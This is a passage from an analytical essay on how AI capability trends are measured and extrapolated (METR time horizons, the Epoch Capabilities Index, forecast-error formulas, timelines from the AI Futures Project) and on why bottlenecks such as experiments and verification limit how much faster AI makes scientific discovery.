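In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

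| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks are used. With the new collection of tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line since 2023 steeper. The measure is least certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

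A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart of time horizons doesn't show that the underlying ability grew steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability grew steadily, the time horizon would rise quickly through the first range and more slowly through the second.

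By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

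### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models score close to zero at first and close to full marks at the end. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

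expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark place the two on a common scale, which can then continue after the old benchmark becomes too easy.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. At 14 points a year, the record would reach about 300 by the end of 2035. Nobody knows what a system with that score could do. As with IQ, the statistical model determines the size of a point, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability.

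### Reading a date off the line

The time horizon is easier to interpret, so forecasters often use it to estimate when AI will reach a given level:

date = starting date + doubling time × log2(target / current level)

Going from 12 hours in early February 2026 to 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, would take a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Line fitted to models | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
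|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | November 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by more than two years. The starting level's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings and adds another 16 months of uncertainty at the middle rate.

Cotra's own forecast shows how quickly such a reading can become outdated. In mid-January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a faster recent trend. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6, released within weeks of the forecast, accounted for about 1.3 of them.

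Extending the line to the end of 2035 gives a horizon of about two thousand working years at the slowest of the three rates and over a million at the middle one. METR could never time a person on such a task, and horizons would become untestable long before 2035. A forecaster who uses this measure therefore has to decide which finite horizon would be enough for research.

### How the error grows with distance

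In "How predictable is technological progress?" (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how fast the uncertainty of such an extrapolation should grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's performance or cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent.

If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, then h years of them add up to a variance of K² × h. The forecaster also has to estimate the average yearly change from m years of data, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. An error in the yearly change grows in proportion to the distance, so after h years it contributes K² × h²/m. Together:

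variance of the log forecast = K² × (h + h²/m)

Suppose that a quantity doubles every year, that K is 0.3, and that the forecaster has five years of data. With K at 0.3, growth in a typical year lies between about 1.5-fold and 2.7-fold. For a forecast nine years ahead:

median = 2^9 = 512

variance = 0.09 × (9 + 81/5) = 2.27, so the standard deviation is 1.51

exp(1.96 × 1.51) = 19.1

Dividing and multiplying the median by 19.1 gives a 95 per cent range from about 27-fold to 9,800-fold.

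| Years ahead | Median growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 2.2 to 29 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 5 to 205 |
| 9 | 512-fold | 27 to 9,800 |

Of the 25.2 in the nine-year calculation, 16.2 comes from not knowing the true trend and 9 from future shocks. More history would therefore help a lot, and twenty years of data would narrow the range to between about 60-fold and 4,300-fold. The error seems smaller when measured in time, because a factor of 19 is 4.3 doublings, or about four years of progress either way.

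Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels. For each past year, they forecast later years using only the data available up to that point, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were larger because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another like it. Once they allowed for this correlation, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. With the correlation that best fitted their data, the range in the example widens to between about 11-fold and 24,000-fold.

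This is good evidence that simple extrapolation works for technologies whose trend persists, and that forecasters can state its error in advance. AI capability is harder to extrapolate. Solar panel prices can be compared across decades, whereas METR had to change its tasks within a year. The formula also doesn't account for ceilings or lasting changes in the trend.

### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

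An S-curve starts out exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. In its standard form, the logistic curve, the level at time t is:

x = L × e / (1 + e), where e = exp(r × (t − t₀))

L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Early on, e is tiny, so x is almost exactly L × e, a pure exponential. Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential gives 1 / (1 + e), which equals 1 − x/L. The curve is therefore 1 per cent below the exponential when it reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 10 per cent below when it reaches 10 per cent.

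A gap of 10 per cent is invisible in most data because, with K at 0.3, an ordinary year moves the series by three times as much. Yet if the quantity doubles every year at first, it rises from 10 per cent of its ceiling to half in only 3.2 years. A forecaster who extended the exponential for nine years from the 10 per cent mark would predict a value 51 times the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to the early data does not solve this, because many ceilings fit those data almost equally well.

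People have made mistakes in both directions. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, would end in its current form because there is only one internet to learn from. Talk of a plateau was common at the time. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text they have not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, described these as the first information from a closed laboratory to support the view that pretraining had not levelled off.

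Intel made the opposite mistake in 2002, when its chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, expected processors to run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. Clock speeds had risen exponentially for decades, but they stalled at around 4 gigahertz around 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers then put several processors on each chip, so performance still kept rising.

Clock speed reached a limit while computing as a whole kept improving, and any one way of improving AI may likewise reach a limit without ending overall progress. A forecaster can sometimes identify a physical limit before it appears in the data, as engineers could have done with the heat that limited clock speed, but it is much harder to know whether another method will then take over.

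### Breaks in the trend

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024. Epoch AI found this acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, starting at about the time reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

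METR estimates that Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its earlier rate, which suggests that the trend steepened again in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. On that reading, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and AI that speeds up AI research may have contributed little to Anthropic's doubling. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with different selections of models and finds that a single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well.

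METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

The sharpest break in trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

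*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's article, reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months at the new rate and in more than three years at the old one. But the new rate can't last until 2035, because it would bring the loss from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and a model with zero loss would predict every piece of text with certainty.

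The steep stretch may partly reflect a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of ordinary research at once. A company can clear such a backlog only once. This explanation does not assume that AI sped up the research, and gw considers it the default.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

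When a trend breaks, a line fitted to the whole record has the wrong slope, but a line fitted only to the period after the break uses very little data. Cutting the data in the earlier example from five years to two widens the range for nine years ahead from 27–9,800 to 8–32,000. The newest trend is therefore a weak basis for a forecast to 2035, even though it may well be the best guide to 2027.

### AI that does AI research

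A trend could also keep steepening if AI does more of the research that improves AI. Some of the best evidence on this is in OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to assign, so the figures understate the agents' progress if the researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve.

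METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain from one change of model, but the experiment tested only one task, and the result of that task is easy to measure.

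AI performs much worse inside companies than the capability trends suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with the companies' own data on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its benchmark results, doubling every 131 days, it would lag them by less than two years. The more serious problem for the trend is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will grow, and dates forecast from the benchmark trend will be increasingly too early. Four months of data from one company are too little to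 show whether it will.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines these kinds of evidence to estimate when AI will reach certain capabilities. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The group defines this arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

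| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of work that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

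The dates agree well, but they are not independent. Several rely on the same few reports from Anthropic and METR, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest reason for changing their forecast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic, and they used that guess to derive a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

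Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already acknowledged a more basic problem in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their original model used the time horizon to predict when AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers. Although the time horizon can be measured, they wrote that it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

The group's dates have moved a great deal. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress on its measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 per cent. Then the forecasts began to look too slow. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for replacing software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In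 August he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent, and by November the whole group expected one in 2027. Regular public revision is good practice, but a date that moves by a year or more within months is uncertain by at least that much.

### Limits on compute, money and data

Even if AI automates AI research in 2027, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to. The second could still fail, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power, which is evidence against the strongest versions of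 the claim that it limits progress. But Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later.

Computing power can't keep growing at its current rate to 2035 because it would become too expensive. At the rate of 2.5-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, it would grow about 3,800-fold in nine years. Even if computation per dollar rises 40 per cent a year, spending would have to rise about 180-fold. Companies already spend several hundred billion dollars a year on AI infrastructure, so annual spending would approach the present output of the world economy.

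Revenue has so far grown fast enough to attract the investment. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. These rates cannot last either. Revenue of $100 billion that grew 4.7-fold a year would exceed the size of today's world economy in less than five years. AI could make the economy grow much faster, but an AI forecast that relies on this assumes the economic effects it is supposed to help predict.

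Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit. Developers could expand it quickly because it started as a small part of training. If it takes up 1 per cent of a company's computing budget and its share grows tenfold a year, it uses the whole budget after two years and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. This one-off expansion may account for part of the steep trend since 2024.

The supply of text written by people is also finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in "Will we run out of data?" (2024) that developers would use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Models can generate new training material, most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can reject wrong answers. In much of biology and chemistry, rejecting a wrong answer requires an experiment.

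Better algorithms could make up for part of a slowdown in computing power and data. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who expect very fast progress, still assume that growth in training compute and human research staff will slow, and they rely on AI systems that do research to compensate. Without help from those systems, the capability trend should flatten well before 2035.

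### From a capability score to a discovery

Even with a perfect forecast of capability scores, we would not know how many discoveries AI will make. Most scores come from self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when a person has to judge the work. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that passed the tests of a well-known programming benchmark. When models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

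A discovery also requires many steps to all succeed. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks, an AI completes each one 46 per cent of the time, and nobody notices a failure until the end. The project then succeeds 0.04 per cent of the time. If the success rate per task doubles to 92 per cent, the project succeeds 43 per cent of the time, about a thousand times as often. But if the AI can detect each failure immediately and try again, it needs an average of 2.2 attempts per task at the lower rate and 1.1 at the higher one, so the same improvement only halves the work.

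The same rise in a capability score can therefore transform one field and barely change another, depending on how early researchers can detect mistakes. Forecasters have identified the important thresholds only after models crossed them. OpenAI could link a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had reached that level and produced the results, and nobody has a comparable number for medicine.

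## Why faster research tasks do not give equally faster discovery

A research project combines reading, calculation, experiments and checking, and AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others. The slow steps then take up most of the time. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much work people and laboratories still have to do, even if AI does its part very quickly.

### The speed-up formula

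In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose that a project takes one year, and that AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s years, and the rest still takes 1 − p years. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

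If AI does half of the work instantly, the project goes twice as fast. If it makes nine tenths of the work ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast (1 / (0.1 + 0.09)).

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
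| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up a share p of the work, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1 / (1 − p). A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to speed up at least nine tenths of the work, and at exactly nine tenths, that part would have to take no time at all. With 95 per cent of the work, AI would have to do its part 19 times as fast as people.

Better AI can raise either s, its speed relative to humans, or p, the share of the work it does. If AI does half of the work at ten times human speed, the overall speed-up is 1.8. Raising AI's speed to 100 times human speed increases the overall speed-up only to 2.0. Extending AI to three quarters of the work, still at ten times human speed, increases it to 3.1.

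The formula describes a single project whose steps happen one after another. In a laboratory running many projects, the slowest stage limits output. In an example from Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), AI raises the number of promising candidates a group finds from ten a month to 100, but the number the laboratory can test rises only from eight to ten, an increase of a quarter.

### Weak links in the economy and in research

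Aghion, Jones and Jones make a more general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They start from William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy. When food became cheap, people did not eat much more of it, and their spending moved to things that were still expensive to produce. Growth may therefore depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

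How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the scarce ones weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes:

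output with AI / output without = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, this equals 1 / (1 − c), the same as the speed-up formula with instant AI. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

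As σ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears. The earlier formula that combined AI effort and other inputs with a weight w has a σ of 1, so it allows unlimited progress from AI effort alone. Its results are therefore optimistic if experiments are essential.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the weak-link model to research budgets and takes up Amodei's question of how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything that third pays for, the speed-up formula would give 1.5. Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 because his model lets laboratories move their money. Once the machines' tasks cost nothing, that third of the budget goes to the remaining tasks and raises spending on them by half, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

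The second factor of 1.5 assumes that money buys speed. A laboratory can hire more technicians, but it can't pay mice to age faster.

With this freedom to move money, AI has to take over only about half of the tasks people now do to produce a tenfold gain, rather than affect nine tenths of the work. This assumes that machines are infinitely productive at all their tasks. If they are only ten times as productive as now, they have to take over about 80 per cent of people's tasks. If they take over just a quarter, progress can be at most four times as fast, however productive they are.

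In the illustrative calculation with b = 2, a century of progress in a decade required an average of 134 times today's research effort. In the same model, if laboratories can't move their money, AI would have to leave less than 0.75 per cent of the work untouched to reach that level, because 1/0.0075 is about 134. If they can move it freely, the untouched share can be as high as 8.6 per cent.

All of these figures for research assume that σ is 1/2. An earlier study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value close to that for the median field. But it compared teams of different people, so the result may not apply to machines. As a more intuitive reason for the assumption, Jones notes that his computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that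 factor.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The scientists studied by Liao and colleagues often ask AI to suggest what to investigate, so this is less true than it was.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) considers the slower path more likely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts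 growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do.

The historical data cannot settle this. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". From those results, they estimated that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was actually half as fast as the results indicate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

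### What scientists report

The best evidence on which research tasks AI speeds up is the September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech group. Codreanu and colleagues started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. They kept only work-related interactions from occupations in which research is common, then used another classifier to pick out scientific tasks. This left about 360,000 conversations, according to Sina. Quantitative analysis and modelling made up 42 per cent of them, followed by writing and communicating results. People in core research jobs used Gemini about 2.7 times as much as their share of employment would predict.

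The team also compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, which predict things like protein structures, material properties and the weather. These models cover all 26 broad fields in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and 83 per cent of its subfields. Scientists use them about as much as they use coding assistants. The specialised models and chatbots mostly do different tasks. A biologist might use a chatbot to write the code for an analysis and AlphaFold to predict the protein's shape, so the two kinds of AI together speed up a larger share of the project than either does alone.

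The third source was a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the well-known saving of nearly seven hours a week is the average among researchers who reported a net saving, about three quarters of the total. If the rest saved nothing, the average for everyone is about five hours. For a scientist who works 45 hours a week, saving five hours is a speed-up of 1.13 times, compared with 1.18 times for seven hours.

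These speed-ups are small compared with the forecasts of tenfold progress, though they do not include any improvement in the quality of the work. Respondents spent nearly 30 per cent of the saved time on producing more research, about 20 per cent on experiments and data collection, and another 20 per cent on harder questions. More than four-fifths said their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years.

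When asked what holds their research back most, 24 per cent of researchers named physical experiments and data collection, more than named anything else. The figure was 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering. Researchers in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on this work, more than they spend analysing data. If eight hours of a 45-hour week still went on it, research could speed up by a factor of at most 5.6, even if AI did everything else instantly. The limit on how much faster projects finish may well be lower, because projects also have to wait for processes such as the growth of a cell culture, which take time even when the researcher is working on something else.

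Checking AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of those who save time with AI use more than a tenth of that time to check its output, and 46 per cent use more than a quarter. Some researchers call this checking time the verification tax. Gamble (2026) says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that it is highest in the health and life sciences. Codreanu does not expect it to disappear as models improve, because replication and expert judgement are part of the scientific method.

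41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if the bottleneck argument is right. But a backlog also grows when ideas become easy to generate and most of them are poor, and then little is lost by leaving them untested. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. The scientists estimated the time savings themselves, and Google sells some of the tools, so a measured change in output would be stronger evidence.

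### More papers on fewer topics

Publication records offer one such measure. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. A language model identified the ones that used AI. Compared with expert labels, it had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and both missed papers and false alarms lower the score.

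One study found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Across science, however, AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The study was first posted in 2024 as *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*.

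The threefold difference does not show that AI tripled anyone's output, because scientists with more money, larger teams or more ambition may be more likely to adopt AI and would publish more even without it. Most of the period also came before chatbots, so the results mainly describe earlier kinds of machine learning. An experiment inside a research laboratory could separate AI's effect from existing differences between scientists. A much-cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers claimed to measure AI's effect on materials discovery, but it is not evidence, because MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

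A 4.63 per cent loss of breadth is small compared with the difference in the number of papers. It matters more for breakthroughs than for ordinary results, because some breakthroughs open lines of work that few people were pursuing. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests how this narrowing could happen. More than 60 per cent of respondents said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, but nearly half said it pushed them towards safer, incremental projects, and fewer than 30 per cent had become more willing to take on risky ones. AI works best on questions where data are plentiful and results are easy to check, so it makes questions of that kind more attractive.

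AlphaFold, by contrast, broadened research. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was already known with proteins for which AlphaFold supplied the first structural information. Basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the first, because the new information made neglected proteins easier to study. Whether AI narrows science therefore depends partly on whether it needs existing data or supplies missing data.

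### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even large gains in AI capability will change the world slowly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. For example, factories gained little from electricity while they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much useful knowledge comes only from acting in the world, such as by testing a drug on people, and that ethics and safety limit how fast anyone can do this.

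In "Could AI slow science?", published the same year, they described a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers grows exponentially while progress stays constant or slows. A tool that produces more papers doesn't help if the shortage is of something else. They compared using AI to speed up science to widening a highway in front of a tollbooth. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, uses the same image to ask why the tollbooth is there.

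One explanation is that scientists have limited attention and build careers on publication counts. In a crowded field, readers fall back on work that is already famous, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. If AI increases the number of papers, it could worsen this crowding and slow progress.

Errors are another concern, because many scientists who use machine learning have little training in it. A common mistake is leakage, in which information about the correct answers gets into a model's training data and makes the model look more accurate than it is. A 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 fields.

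Finally, accurate predictions can make a wrong theory look right. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth improved their forecasts by adding more circles to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could have done this very well and prolonged belief in the wrong theory.

The growing number of thin papers on arXiv supports the part of their argument about production, but it doesn't show that discovery has slowed, since readers may ignore the extra papers. Crowded journals also can't explain why chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going, because a company judges a new chip by whether it works. The problems in that industry became harder, and more research effort helps with hard problems. The attention argument is strongest in fields where a paper's influence depends on its readers' judgement. It is weaker where a result's worth can be shown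 quickly, as happened with AI's proofs of long-open mathematical problems in 2026.

### Ways around the slow steps

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and to the economists, is that people respond to bottlenecks. Coey (2025) argued that production methods can change, and that when one sector becomes far more productive than another, people have strong incentives to find substitutes for whatever is still scarce. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey says that economists and AI optimists make different forecasts mainly because they disagree about how serious weak links are.

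AI could reduce the number of experiments, automate the ones that remain, or free people to work on them. For example, a hypothetical project takes ten months, with four spent on thinking and analysis and six on experiments.

| Change, added to those above it | Thinking | Experiments | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 months | 6 months | 1 |
| AI thinks ten times as fast | 0.4 | 6 | 1.6 |
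| Better design halves the number of experiments | 0.4 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Automation doubles the speed of each experiment | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

Halving the number of experiments helps much more than speeding up thinking further, since even instant thinking would raise the overall speedup only from 1.6 times to 1.7 times.

Better choice of experiments could be the first improvement to arrive, because it requires no new equipment. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, told R&D World that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. A laboratory that tests ten hypotheses a month makes one finding if one in ten is right, and three if AI can raise that share to three in ten. A long backlog of untested hypotheses is then useful, because it gives the AI more to choose from. But somebody has to decide what to optimise. Codreanu told Gamble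 that an easy test may settle only a minor point, while an expensive and uncertain one could be worth much more.

Work on automated laboratories has begun. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers elsewhere will specify what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them and return the data to the model. The laboratory plans to produce and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or less than $70 of grant money per protein. According to a Reuters report relayed by Sina, Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory near San Francisco and has tried connecting Claude to robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

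James Zou of Stanford, who builds AI systems for research, gave Hall a more cautious view. Existing automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and they can be prohibitively expensive. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Robots that handle real materials also raise safety questions that software does not.

Scientists already put about a fifth of the time they save into experiments and data collection, which are slow steps in research. Someone who saves seven hours a week therefore gains roughly an hour and a half for this work. If they now spend eight hours a week on it, that is an increase of less than a fifth, and equipment may limit what they can do with the extra time. There are good reasons to expect bottlenecks to ease, but most of that change has yet to happen, and new laboratories take years to build.

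### The cost of checking a result

Fields differ greatly in how much it costs to find out whether an idea is right, and this may be the best single guide to where AI will speed up discovery. Let g be the cost of producing a hypothesis, k the cost of checking it and h the fraction of hypotheses that turn out to be correct. Then:

cost per confirmed result = (g + k) / h

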